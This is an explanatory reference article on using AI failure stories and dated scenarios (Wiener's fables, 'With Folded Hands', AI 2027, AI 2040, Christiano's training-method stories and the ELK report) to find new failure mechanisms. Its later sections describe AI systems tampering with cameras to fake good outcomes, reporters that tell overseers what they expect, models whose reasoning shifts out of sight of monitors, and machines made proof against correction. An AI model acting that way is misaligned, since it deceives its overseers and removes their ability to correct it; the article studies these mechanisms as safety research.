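# Writing failure stories to discover how AI could go wrong

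## What AI failure stories are and what would count as a discovery

An AI failure story is a concrete narrative, with actors and a sequence of events, that ends in serious harm from artificial intelligence. AI risk researchers, novelists, forecasters and people on internet forums write them, and they range in length from a paragraph to a book. People disagree about whether writing them ever reveals a way for AI to go wrong that nobody had stated before, or whether it mostly adds characters and dates to dangers people already knew about.

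*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, by the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), contains a very short failure story. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity. The factory makes far more bottles than anyone will buy, and the unsold stock bankrupts the owner, who learns too late that production should have stopped six months earlier.

Without the bottles and the owner, the story still contains a causal claim. Someone gives a machine a target that stands in for what they want (here, output stands in for profit). At first, hitting the target also gets them what they want. Later it no longer does, but the machine keeps hitting the target. Because it works faster than news of the damage reaches anyone who could stop it, the correction comes too late. This is the story's *failure mechanism*, the causal chain that produces the harm, stated without characters,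 dates or setting.

Stories with quite different plots can share the same mechanism. In the same article, Wiener imagined a learning machine that decides when to push the button in a nuclear war. Its designers can't train it on real wars, because fighting enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first. So they train it on war games, and it finds a policy that counts as a win under the games' scoring even though the country is lost. This story includes a reason the designers had to use a stand-in, which the bottle factory story lacks.

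Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, once suggested that an AI given the job of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, might take over all of Earth's resources to build the computers it needs. In November 2026, an AI did help prove the hypothesis, without taking over Earth's resources. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reported that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, had found a proof, and that independent mathematicians had checked it by computer. Minsky's story therefore no longer works as a forecast, but the mechanism behind it holds up better. Extra resources help with almost any goal, so a capable enough system with an open-ended goal and no constraints has a reason to seize them. The proof shows that a hard task doesn't always lead an AI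 to do this, but finding out whether it ever does needs other evidence.

People who work on AI risk also talk about *threat models*, a term they borrowed from computer security. A threat model describes what could cause a harm, by what path and under what conditions, precisely enough to guide a defense. For the bottle factory, it would include how fast the line runs, who can switch it off, and how long sales figures take to reach the owner. Someone with those details might notice that a weekly inventory report would have saved the business.

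A few more terms appear in nearly every story about AI. *Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. The bottle factory is a mild case. *Takeover* means that AI systems gain control that humans cannot take back. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Whether the writer makes it slow or fast determines how long the humans in the story have to react. A *multipolar* story involves many powerful actors or AI systems, none of them dominant.

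### Four uses for one kind of story

People write these stories for different reasons. Some want to discover a failure mechanism they hadn't thought of, and hope that having to say what happens next will expose it. Others want to forecast, as in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario written forward one period at a time. Others test a proposed safeguard by trying to write a believable, detailed account in which it works, to see where they get stuck. Still others want to persuade. *AI Risk Concrete Stories*, a topic page by Dakara and Pfau on the forum LessWrong, describes the whole genre in similar terms, saying that people often use such stories to make abstract risks feel tangible.

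A story can do one of these jobs very well and be useless for another. In the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom included in a 2003 paper, an AI ordered to make paperclips turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Bostrom does not expect this to happen as such. The story is worthless as a forecast, but it has probably introduced more people to misalignment than any technical paper. Conversely, a careful month-by-month forecast may get its dates right without containing any danger that readers hadn't met elsewhere.

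The jobs can even conflict during the writing. In *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (McCaffery, 1991), the science-fiction author says that accuracy can get in the way of a story, and that a writer in the middle of one may pick the least probable event just because it is unexpected. That is a terrible habit for a forecaster, but it might be harmless or even helpful for someone looking for overlooked dangers.

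In this reference, stories are judged by whether they lead to discoveries. A story that leads to none may still be an excellent forecast or finally get a minister to pay attention.

### From wish tales to forum posts

The fear that machines will end up in charge is older than computers. Wiener traced it to the Victorian writer Samuel Butler, and complained that people still dismissed Butler because they assumed a machine could only do what its maker had put into it. The story closest to modern worries is probably Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands" (*Astounding Science Fiction*, July 1947). Its robots have orders to serve people and keep them from harm, and they carry out those orders until nobody is allowed to do anything. According to the writer Frederik Pohl, Minsky thought *The Humanoids*, the novel that followed, was the best nontechnical description yet written of how real artificial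 intelligence was likely to operate.

Wiener drew on folk tales. In a 1949 essay, which Vice later quoted, he compared learning machines to a genie that won't go back in the bottle. By 1960 he had a small collection of such tales, including W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man uses a magic talisman to wish for £200. An official from the factory where his son works then tells him that the machinery has killed the boy and that the company is offering £200 in consolation. Wiener concluded from such tales that magic grants a wish exactly as worded, regardless of what else the wisher cares about.

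He then illustrated the problem of speed with the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and can't make it stop. If the boy had gone looking for the counter-spell in his master's library, Wiener observed, he might have drowned before he found it. Being able to stop a machine is no use unless we learn in time that it needs stopping. Wiener compared this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but he can't stand up because he gets no signals about where his legs are. He advised that before we start a fast machine that nobody can interrupt, we should be quite sure its purpose is the one we really want "and not merely a colorful imitation of it."

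The current wave of stories dates from about 2019, and much of it appeared on LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum. The best-known early examples are alignment researcher Paul Christiano's "What failure looks like", about a gradual loss of control, and Andrew Critch's Production Web, about failure among many companies at once. Dakara and Pfau's page lists 44 posts, but these include survey papers and a news item about the British prime minister as well as fiction, so fewer than 44 are stories.

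In a 2021 question session, a participant asked Christiano why people had written so little about concrete ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. He guessed at several reasons. Anything concrete is almost certainly wrong, so people retreat to vaguer accounts that they can defend. It isn't clear what to do with a finished story, and most researchers have another project whose benefits they can see. Writing a story is slow and hard, and any detailed one written in a reasonable amount of time will look obviously wrong to a reader with the right background. That is demoralizing, especially if critics then use the error against the writer's whole position. And many of the people most interested in the future expected a very fast takeoff, which leaves less to tell, and felt that most of it had already been said.

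Most of these are reasons not to publish a forecast. They are much weaker as objections to a search for mechanisms, since a story can get every company and year wrong and still contain a causal chain worth knowing. The complaint that stories have no clear purpose is different, because a reliable record of discoveries would answer it.

Christiano also said in that session that he thought of a threat model as a model of the whole space of threats, which everyone can make for themselves, and not as a short list of things to be found. Another participant preferred the security sense, in which an analyst divides up the space and calls one piece a threat model. But if the space is continuous, it is harder to say what counts as a discovery, because whether a story has found something new depends partly on how finely someone divides the space. Christiano evidently believed there were still gaps,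 since he named one region that he thought nobody had written up well, in which a fairly weak AI takes over because the human world is already falling apart.

### A test for novelty

Fixing the questions in advance helps keep the divisions fair. These three are this reference's own. The field has no agreed standard, and other people would divide things differently.

1. Can someone state the story's causal chain without its characters and dates?
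2. Did an earlier text state that chain?
3. Does the chain imply a warning sign or a remedy that earlier accounts did not?

A story can be classified only if someone can restate its causal chain. A story that includes "and then the AI got out" without explaining how is missing a mechanism, even if it is gripping. A chain that can be restated falls into one of three classes. It is a *new mechanism* if its central causal step appears in no earlier text and gives people something new to watch for or do. It is a *new link* if earlier texts contained the steps separately, the story is the first to join them, and the combination has a practical consequence of its own. Otherwise, it is an *illustration* of a known mechanism.

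Asking for a practical consequence deals with Christiano's point. Anyone can make a story technically unprecedented by moving it from a bottle factory to a yogurt factory, but if the new story calls for the same alarm and off switch, it counts as the same mechanism.

The warning sign also has to be specific to the story's mechanism. Proving the Riemann Hypothesis, for example, is a sign of an AI's ability. It fits nearly every takeover story equally well, so it can't show that any one of them contains something the others missed. It may still be a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calling the proof the challenge that people had most often named in advance as such a sign.

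A single earlier text that states the same idea shows that a story's idea wasn't new, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Any judgment that an idea was new is therefore provisional, especially for old fiction, where there are thousands of magazine stories to search.

Even if a story is the first text to contain some mechanism, writing it may not have produced the idea. The author may have worked out the mechanism a year earlier and then picked a plot to present it. Wiener's bottle factory seems to be such a case. It appears late in the article, after he has already argued that machines outrun our understanding of them, and nothing suggests that he learned anything by inventing it. Showing that writing produced an idea requires an outline or early draft without the mechanism and a later one with it, or at least the author's testimony about when the idea came. Testimony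 is weaker evidence, since people are not very good at remembering where their ideas came from.

### The test applied to "With Folded Hands"

Underhill sells clumsy household androids in the small town of Two Rivers. He finds a new shop staffed by sleek black robots called humanoids, whose motto is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." They offer every household a free trial. They ask Underhill to sign over his property in exchange for their service, and when he refuses, they explain politely that human enterprise is no longer necessary. His bank, impressed by the humanoids' deposit, stops lending to him. The trucking firm that delivers his stock has already signed. When he runs a stop light, the officer who pulls him over is a humanoid, who tells him that driving is too dangerous for people and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver.

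The humanoids perform brain surgery on people who resist, and those people come home content. Underhill's lodger, Sledge, turns out to be the inventor. His earlier discovery had led to a war that destroyed his planet, so he built the humanoids to look after humanity. To prevent anyone from misusing them, he made them proof against human interference. He and Underhill try to destroy the central brain and fail. The humanoids operate on Sledge too, and Underhill goes home to sit with folded hands because there is nothing left for him to do.

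The causal chain is easy to separate from the plot. A designer gives very capable machines the goal of protecting people, without limiting how far protection may go. Because he fears misuse, he also makes sure that nobody can change the goal. The machines are better and cheaper than the alternatives, so individuals and firms hand over their work and property one by one, mostly voluntarily. Nearly everything people do carries some risk, so the machines end up protecting people by stopping them from acting. When people object, the machines treat the objection as one more kind of unhappiness to cure. By then nobody can repair the goal, because the safeguard against misuse also blocks well-meant changes.

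Much of what is in Williamson's novelette appears in earlier texts. Butler had machines gaining control, and the wish tales had servants who follow instructions to absurd lengths. The closest precedent is Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from a 1942 story. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* says that Williamson's motto makes the same basic points more briefly. Stoddard's *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of “benevolence”* presents the novelette as an example of science fiction's habit of answering earlier science fiction. Anyone who thinks about how much harm a tireless robot could prevent can see the problem in the clause about inaction, so on that point Williamson was drawing out a consequence of a rule his readers knew.

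None of the earlier stories explains the lock the way Williamson's does. In the wish tales, the magic is hard to undo simply because it is magic, whereas Sledge's machines can't be corrected because a well-meaning person took a sensible precaution against a different danger. This changes the practical lesson. The wish tales suggest wishing carefully, and Asimov's laws suggest building good rules into the robot. Williamson's story suggests leaving somebody able to change the rules after seeing them at work, even though this leaves an opening for misuse. It also suggests a warning sign that an alarm triggered only by injuries would miss, which is that people are allowed to do fewer and fewer things even as accidents fall and they say they are happy.

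That makes it a new link between unlimited protection and a safeguard that blocks repair. It falls short of a new mechanism because the biggest step, a protective rule that a machine follows too far, was already more or less present in Asimov. McCaffery describes the story as a recognized pioneer of the idea that benevolent machines could destroy people, which is mild support, though interviewers tend to be generous. Someone who knows the magazines of the 1930s better might still find the whole chain in one of them.

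Williamson's testimony is mixed on whether writing the story produced the link. He told McCaffery that he usually began with an abstract theme and then built a narrative to express it, which sounds as if he designed the story to illustrate an idea he already had. But he also said that this particular theme came from looking at an unfinished story about an astronaut whose robot companion couldn't be hurt by gravity or extreme temperatures. It made him feel how inferior people are to machines in many ways, and in his notes this became the theme that the perfect machine would prove perfectly destructive. So a story did give him the idea, but it was an earlier one, and the idea was in his notes before he finished the novelette. Much later he decided that the novelette's emotional force came from his infancy on a remote Mexican ranch, where his mother, afraid of scorpions, kept him in a crib too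 long.

Williamson was recalling this about forty years later, and his account explains the machines' perfection better than it explains Sledge's precaution, which is the part that passes the test. The lock may have been in his notes from the start, or he may have come up with it while working out the plot because he needed a reason why the inventor couldn't simply switch the humanoids off. Only his notes and drafts could show which happened.

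## Writing a scenario forward one period at a time

A scenario is a story about one possible course of events. It is often dated month by month, and it need not end in failure. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known scenario about AI, came out on April 3, 2025. It describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses its AI systems to build better ones. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit.

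Kokotajlo and colleagues started from the present day and wrote the first period, which ran to mid-2025. Then they asked what would happen next, wrote the following period, and continued until they reached an ending. They scrapped the draft and started over many times before they had a version they found plausible. They say they weren't aiming for any particular ending, and the one they reached was a disastrous race. Afterwards they wrote a second branch from roughly the same premises, because they also wanted to show a more hopeful ending. This time they knew roughly where they wanted to end up and had to find a believable way to get there.

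The team also drew on comments from over 100 people, including dozens of experts, and on about 25 tabletop exercises, role-played simulations in which each participant pursues the aims of an assigned actor. Sentient Futures' *AGI Animals Wargame* describes an adaptation of the team's exercise for people who work on animal welfare. The organizers provided a starting scenario and assigned roles such as governments, AI labs and funders. The players stayed in character and negotiated for four rounds over three hours.

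The prose came late in the work on *AI 2027*. On launch day, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Kokotajlo and the blogger Scott Alexander, who had rewritten the team's material in a livelier style. Alexander said the first version he read was a giant spreadsheet. Whatever the team discovered by working this way, they probably discovered much of it before they had a story.

The earlier *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) used a looser version of the method. AI Impacts, the research group behind it, ran two small workshops where people wrote short scenarios called vignettes. A writer drafts a vignette, asks for comments on its realism, revises it, and repeats this until the criticisms subside. Kokotajlo's team wanted predictive accuracy, whereas AI Impacts mainly wanted to check that abstract views about AI, especially predictions of extinction and proposals for safety, have at least one plausible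 concrete version. It also hoped to build better intuitions, notice recurring themes, reduce bias by considering more possibilities, and keep a collection for others to use.

Revising a scenario until critics stop objecting is a good way to remove mistakes. It could also remove discoveries, because people judge realism by what they already expect and may object to a strange but sound mechanism just as they would to a mistake. Critics also sometimes stop objecting because they are tired.

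### Asking what happens next

The bottle factory shows why writing forward might turn up something new. Someone writing month by month has a full warehouse in March and must decide what the owner does in April. The obvious choice is to stop the line, so to keep the story going, the writer needs a reason why that doesn't happen, such as sales figures that arrive six months late. That reason is part of the failure mechanism, and someone arguing in the abstract can omit it by writing only that the factory overproduces and the owner goes bankrupt.

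The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* adds a second question to ask at each step, which is whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already taken all the actions that best serve its interests, given its constraints and what the others are doing. If a government in the story could gain by stealing a model and hasn't tried, the writer has either missed an event or needs to explain why it hasn't. Tabletop exercises help because a player who plays only China will notice China's opportunities, while a lone writer tracking nine other actors as well may miss them.

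One reader of the post objected that leaders often act on ego or whim, and gave President Trump's tariffs as an example. That limits how far anyone should trust the predictions, but asking the question can still help the writer find a move they overlooked, even if nobody ends up making it.

The project recommends using both questions for *scenario scrutiny*, its term for testing a proposal by writing a story in which it works. It lists six kinds of weakness that the attempt can reveal. Some proposals have nearly no content. A person who calls for democratic, multinational development of advanced AI may try to write its first year and find that their only idea was that democracy is good. Other proposals depend on a bad analogy, such as recommending retraining because it is a standard answer to automation. In a story where AI does all office work, the writer has to say what jobs the retrained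 workers move into and how long those jobs last when AI researchers are also working on robots.

"Beat China" is one goal whose consequences nobody has thought through. The writer Gwern, whom the project quotes, asks what the winner would do with a one-year lead. It could sabotage the Chinese programs, sell China a license, or enjoy the economic growth until China catches up. People who propose treaties tend to make optimistic assumptions, because they forget that countries that were racing the day before they signed will probably look for a way out.

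A policy can also miss the important part of the problem. The project's example places a strict liability law in the world of *AI 2027*, when OpenBrain isn't sure its best system is aligned and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The company can press on and risk losing control of the system, or shut it down and lose the lead. The threat of a lawsuit has little effect on that choice. According to the project, liability might still work well against other dangers, or as part of a larger package.

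The remaining weakness is inconsistency, and the project's example came from its own drafts.

### A pause that nobody could check

For its next scenario, the team wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any programming task the best human engineer can, but faster and more cheaply. While writing this, they realized that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify it, and that much of this technology did not exist. So they went back and added a crash program earlier in the story, called "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" after the American program that sped up COVID-19 vaccines. The AI Futures Project says this also changed its current policy priorities.

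A list of recommendations can include "agree to a pause" and "develop verification" without dates. In a dated story, verification has to be finished before the pause can happen, so somebody has to start developing it early, perhaps years before any politician wants a pause.

This is fairly good evidence that writing can produce an idea. The team that wrote both drafts reports that the earlier one lacked the crash program and the later one had it, and they reported this while the work was still going on, rather than forty years later as Williamson did. But the idea was new mainly to them. Before the team described its discovery, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) had already argued that near-term research and development could make future agreements easier to verify, which counts as an earlier statement of the point under the novelty test.

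The AI Futures Project published the finished scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported it as a call to slow the race to superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans in every way. The scenario is a recommendation in the form of a story. In it, the two countries make a deal in 2029, open their AI research to the public, let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and delay superintelligence until 2040. The team doesn't expect governments to do this, but it does try to predict what would follow if they did.

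The gap that the team found in its draft still exists in the real world. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander estimates that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot system that Amodo is building, though the company has an obvious interest in the matter. Friedman is more doubtful in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He points out that the project itself rates core parts of the work as not started or not on track, while the story goes from immature prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years.

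The team says the writing also exposed many smaller conflicts. The policy researcher Séb Krier had complained that it isn't very hard to design a scenario that favors a particular outcome. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the team answered that it is very hard if the scenario also has to be coherent. They had often written up an idea they liked, found that it contradicted another part of the plan, and had to choose between the two.

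Outside readers mostly credit the team for the details. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* calls the underlying deal old and simple, and says the team's contribution was trying to work out how to implement it. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review by someone who had already analyzed a similar pause, still found some of the added detail surprising. Andy Masley, an early reader quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, was agnostic about the assumptions but had trouble finding flaws in what the team derived from them.

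### From a gap in a plan to a failure mechanism

Missing verification technology is a reason a plan might not work, but a failure mechanism must also explain how the harm comes about. *AI 2040* prompted a reader to suggest a better candidate for such a mechanism.

The plan is meant to prevent an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research, which produces better AI systems that speed it up further. From about 2030 the deal holds back progress in AI software, but the world keeps building AI chips. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the researcher Tom Davidson asks what would happen if the deal then broke down. He estimates that the world's computing power for AI grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster.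 If the deal collapsed in 2033, after two tenfold increases, the explosion would therefore be about 25 times faster than if there had never been a deal. If it collapsed in 2040, after four, the explosion would be roughly 600 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks after a collapse in 2033 and less than a day after one in 2040.

These figures are uncertain. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* estimates that a tenfold change has about a sixfold effect, with an 80% confidence interval of 3.5 to 8. Compounding those bounds over four steps gives a range of 150 to about 4,000 times. Even a factor of 150 would shorten a year to two and a half days.

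The general mechanism is that pausing one ingredient of a dangerous process lets another ingredient pile up. The longer the pause lasts, the worse its collapse would be and the more tempting it is to cheat. A single secret project could win within days, and anyone who suspects a rival of planning one has a reason to go first.

Davidson says he raised the problem when he commented on a draft. In a podcast interview from late July, which Rodriguez and Cox (2026) excerpt, Kokotajlo described it as a side effect of pursuing three of the plan's principles in isolation: buying time, publishing research and spreading AI widely. The plan therefore has a fourth principle, that the new data centers should be destroyed if the deal fails. This is why, in the scenario, America puts its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China puts its own in Canada, within America's. The team calls this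 mutually assured compute destruction.

Davidson then checks whether anyone would carry out the threat. In nuclear deterrence, a country doesn't strike first because it expects the other to strike back. But if America breaks the AI deal, China can either destroy the American data centers and lose its own in return, or keep its own and join the race, so fear of retaliation protects the country that broke the deal. Later in the story, China would also have to destroy the chip factories and robots to stop America from quickly rebuilding, and by then these make up most of the physical economy.

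The central worry is older than *AI 2040*. People had argued for years that pausing AI while chips accumulate creates an "overhang" that makes later progress more sudden. Combining this worry with a treaty whose punishment clause discourages anyone from punishing may be new. That would make the combination a new link under the novelty test, at least until someone finds an earlier text that makes the same connection. The combination also suggests a different remedy. Davidson leans toward limiting chips first and letting software improve slowly, because a country can add chips later much more easily than it can bring itself to destroy them.

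So asking what happens next can expose a failure mechanism. But this mechanism was in a proposed remedy, which is easy to test because the writer has already said what is supposed to happen. It also took a second person, Davidson, to find it. Davidson could do the arithmetic because the team had made its plan concrete, and nobody could have done that with a proposal that just said "slow down".

### Where the procedure breaks

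Writing a scenario forward can only reveal problems in the parts that somebody writes out. In *AI 2040*, American and Chinese regulators disagree about a risky training method, and the dispute goes up to the two presidents, who bargain, threaten and yell at each other until they reach a deal. The blogger 1a3orn, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan has no procedure for such decisions. Any real procedure might create bad incentives, and the team won't find them if it leaves the procedure vague. A reply from the team's side said that they had debated how much structure to include, and that even the loose version improves on the status quo. That may be a good defense of the plan, but it doesn't show what incentives a specific procedure would create.

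The team also exempted one of the two main actors from the equilibrium question. As Astral Codex Ten explains, America is wise "by narrative fiat" while its rivals have to behave believably. Friedman objects that nobody can stress-test a policy by stipulating the political change it depends on. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post for *AI 2040* noticed a missing branch, in which the American government takes over the AI companies. The commenter argued that voters dislike the companies and that the government already has the legal authority. Whether or not a takeover is likely, asking the equilibrium question should turn up moves like it.

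Even a writer who has every actor follow its incentives soon has too many branches. If each period has three believable continuations, ten periods produce 59,049 different stories. A writer who always picks the most likely continuation, and is right four times out of five, has only about an 11% chance of getting all ten periods right.

Kokotajlo ran into this in 2021 with an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like". He had meant to continue it to superintelligence. But in the scenario's 2027, AI was starting to automate AI research, and he found the situation so confusing and uncertain that, as he told Patel, "I basically just deleted the last chapter." He published the rest. That was sensible for a forecaster but discouraging for anyone looking for failure mechanisms, because the most dangerous events would have begun in the chapter he deleted.

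*AI 2027* continues past that point, with more authors and much more research behind it, but it is still uncertain. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in an appendix that their forecast through 2026 relies heavily on extending existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. During 2027, AI begins to change those trends, and the team thinks events could plausibly move up to five times slower or faster than in the story.

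A single path also makes it hard to tell which details matter. The AI Futures Project admits that it would be awkward to write that the United States nationalizes advanced AI "with 38% probability", so guesses and firm beliefs end up in the same confident prose. It puts its doubts in footnotes, expandable boxes and supplements instead. For example, *AI 2027* names a particular type of Defense Department contract, which a reader can change without losing anything. In a footnote, the team says it chose that type for the sake of concreteness and isn't at all confident about it.

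A much more important detail is how the models reason. Current AI models often write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer or act, and researchers can read this *chain of thought*. In the story, OpenBrain's models switch to reasoning in long lists of numbers that people can't easily interpret. An appendix lists substitutes that would have much the same effect, such as an efficient artificial language, or training that makes the English reasoning look nice to the people monitoring it. But according to the appendix, if the models that automate AI research still reason in mostly honest English, misalignment would be much easier to notice and the story would be considerably more optimistic. The appendices are probably the best place to start looking for mechanisms in *AI 2027*.

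One of the more than a dozen supplements to *AI 2040* lists the plan's assumptions, but readers still had trouble telling what the team wanted from what it expected. This was one of Krier's main complaints. The team conceded that it wished it had done better, but said the difficulty was inherent to the format. Mowshowitz defended the format, arguing that a story has to choose one path out of many. When the researcher Richard Ngo suggested removing the dates, Mowshowitz replied that critics would then have mocked the team for not giving any.

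The best protection against relying too much on one path is to write several. After publishing *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project asked for many competing scenarios, including an indefinite halt, an international AI project modeled on the physics laboratory CERN, and a version of its own plan, suggested by Davidson, that limits chips instead of software. But *AI 2040* took up most of the team's time for a year, so nobody is going to cover many of the 59,049 branches in that much detail. The project says a one-page scenario is better than nothing, and a group could write dozens of those in the time *AI 2040* took.

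## Writing a failure story against a specific training method

Christiano's failure stories often take four or five sentences, have no dates, and target one particular way of training an AI. He explains in his 2021 essay "My research methodology" that he starts with a proposed training method and looks for any plausible story in which it produces an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. If he finds one, he changes or replaces the method and looks for a story in which the new one fails.

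He can also look for flaws in the story. If its details contradict each other or something he knows about the world, he rejects the story and keeps the method for now.

A method also fails if it is uncompetitive, meaning that it makes an AI much more expensive or less capable than one trained without it. Christiano worries that people would then build the unsafe version anyway. Without this rule, a proposal that nobody build anything would count as a success.

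The loop can stop in two ways. He may find a method that is precise enough to program and that he can't break, which is then ready to build and test. Or every method may fail, and he can combine the stories into one account of why alignment might be impossible, or of what else would have to be true about the world for it to work. In 2021 he gave himself a 25–50% chance of finding a method he couldn't break.

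He told the podcaster Daniel Filan that he usually writes down an outline of a program that a neural network might have learned to run, a simple description of the world around it, and an assumption about what training tends to find. He then strips this down to the simplest conditions that still end in doom. The results are barely stories in the ordinary sense, though the three in the essay come closer.

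### Cameras, assistants and atoms

His first target is training on human feedback. An AI watches the world through cameras and learns to predict what they will show after any action it might take. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI chooses plans whose videos it expects them to rate highly.

In the story, the AI comes to understand the world better than the raters do. Some plans would then let it gain influence in ways no rater could notice and use that influence to tamper with the cameras. A faked video can look much better than any real future, so an AI that searches for the best-looking video picks the fake. Christiano thought this was likely to happen eventually but far from certain. More generally, when people judge evidence that the AI can alter, a more thorough search is more likely to find a plan that improves the evidence without improving the world.

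Iterated amplification gives the raters AI assistants. People split a hard question into easier ones for the assistants to answer, and use the combined answers to train a better assistant, which then helps with harder questions.

The story against this method starts with gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which adjusts a network's numbers a little at a time to reduce its errors. Gradient descent produces a model of the physical world from a huge amount of video. The model also predicts events off camera, such as what code a computer is running, and these predictions are worth money. But finding the model took far more computation than the AI uses to answer a question, so the assistants can't reconstruct it piece by piece. Developers who refuse to use the model fall behind, while those who use it may get a plan in which computers off camera end up faking the video, and the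 assistants can't warn them.

Christiano gave Filan a simpler example. Nobody can find the height of the Eiffel Tower by splitting the question into smaller questions, because somebody has to go and look. A network learns an enormous amount of information of this kind in training, and stores it in a form that assistants can't extract by dividing up the work.

Imitative generalization is an attempt to extract that knowledge. Developers search for something like a reference manual instead of training a network to predict the data. The manual has to look plausible to people and let them predict the data themselves.

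In Christiano's story against this method, the AI's best model of the world describes it in terms of atoms and predicts what people will do by simulating their atoms. The AI can also easily read the training data off the simulation, perhaps by looking at the atoms of the computer that stores the data. A manual that predicts equally well has to contain all the facts about atoms. It could also have a chapter explaining which atoms are people, but that chapter wouldn't help predict the data.

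In its simplest form, the search looks for the manual with the highest value of

log P(manual) + log P(data | manual).

The first term is how probable the manual seems beforehand, which falls with every claim added. The second is how well the manual predicts the data. Suppose the chapter on people makes the manual a million times less probable beforehand. The search would keep the chapter only if it made the data at least a million times more probable. The chapter doesn't make the data any more probable, so the search drops it. People can then use the manual to predict every pixel of a video, but not to tell whether anyone in it is alive.

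This story stopped working when Christiano added detail, because the computer is part of the world it has to simulate, and no computer can track every atom of a world that includes itself. The method briefly looked safe again.

Christiano then repaired the story. A real AI would have to take shortcuts in modeling some parts of the world, as people do, but they might not be the same ones. Its concepts might be lower-level than ours, or just alien. A chapter translating them into human terms would still make the manual less probable without improving any prediction. The mechanism only needs an AI whose concepts differ from ours and data that it can predict without translating them, so the atoms were unnecessary. He concluded that this version could probably happen and went back to improving or replacing the method.

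This is the essay's best evidence that concrete detail helps. "The AI might think differently from us" is too vague to refute. The version with atoms was specific enough for readers to find what was wrong with it, and repairing it showed which parts of the story the harm depended on.

### The vault and the reporter

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano worked, built a research problem around this mismatch. In it, an AI runs the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The AI's plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge each plan by what the AI predicts the camera will show. But the camera may show a diamond because the diamond is there, or because a thief has left a convincing fake.

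If the AI predicts the video correctly because it has worked out that there will be a theft, in some sense it knows about the theft. To ask the AI what it knows, developers add a *reporter*, a part of the network that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer honestly in harder ones.

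Training could produce either of two reporters. A *direct translator* puts what the AI has worked out into human terms. A *human simulator* answers with what a person would believe after watching the video. If people judge every training example correctly, both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. If people make even one mistake, the human simulator scores higher because it copies the mistake. Their answers also differ when a theft is too sophisticated for people to detect, which is when people most need an honest answer.

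Christiano and colleagues describe their version of the loop as a game between a builder, who proposes training strategies, and a breaker, who tells stories about how they could fail. To win a round, the breaker has to argue that the model understands the question, gives a clearly wrong answer, and knows the answer is wrong.

In one round, the builder penalizes complicated reporters, since simulating a whole person sounds more complicated than looking something up. The breaker responds by making the AI's model of the world bigger. Translating from the bigger model is more complicated, but simulating the person is not, so once the model is big enough, the human simulator is the simpler reporter.

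In a later round, the builder notices that the AI has to work out what happens in the room before it can predict what the camera will show, so the builder rewards reporters that rely on the early steps of this computation. The breaker then imagines a robber who first tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is compromised, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though it isn't yet settled whether the robber will take it. A reporter can finish sooner if it says "safe" as soon as it can establish *either* that the diamond is safe or that people will think so, and the builder's rule then rewards that reporter instead of the honest one.

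ARC also ran a contest for new strategies. Its *ELK prize results* lists an honorable mention for the idea of rewarding reporters that are sensitive to what is really happening. If the diamond is safe in one situation and stolen in another, but the videos are identical, a human simulator has to give the same answer to both. The reward would therefore favor reporters that can tell the situations apart, though a reporter might also earn it by reacting to some irrelevant difference between them.

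### Which of these ideas were new

The camera story is an illustration under the novelty test because, as Christiano and colleagues point out, there was already a large literature on AI systems that tamper with their own sensors.

The human simulator is also an illustration. They say Yudkowsky's "Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger" discusses essentially the same counterexample. They also give substantial credit for the wider problem of mismatched concepts to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers were interested in the problem long before they were.

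The story about assistants has a better claim to being new. It links camera tampering to a reason why splitting up questions can't reach what the network learned in training. Hiring more assistants therefore won't help, and developers need access to the network's own knowledge. The link looks new, although Christiano had already explored it in an earlier essay, "Inaccessible information". The story about the cautious robber may also be new, since its point is that rewarding early answers can favor dishonest ones. The report's list of related work includes a precedent for the human simulator but none for the robber. Both judgments could change if someone finds an earlier text.

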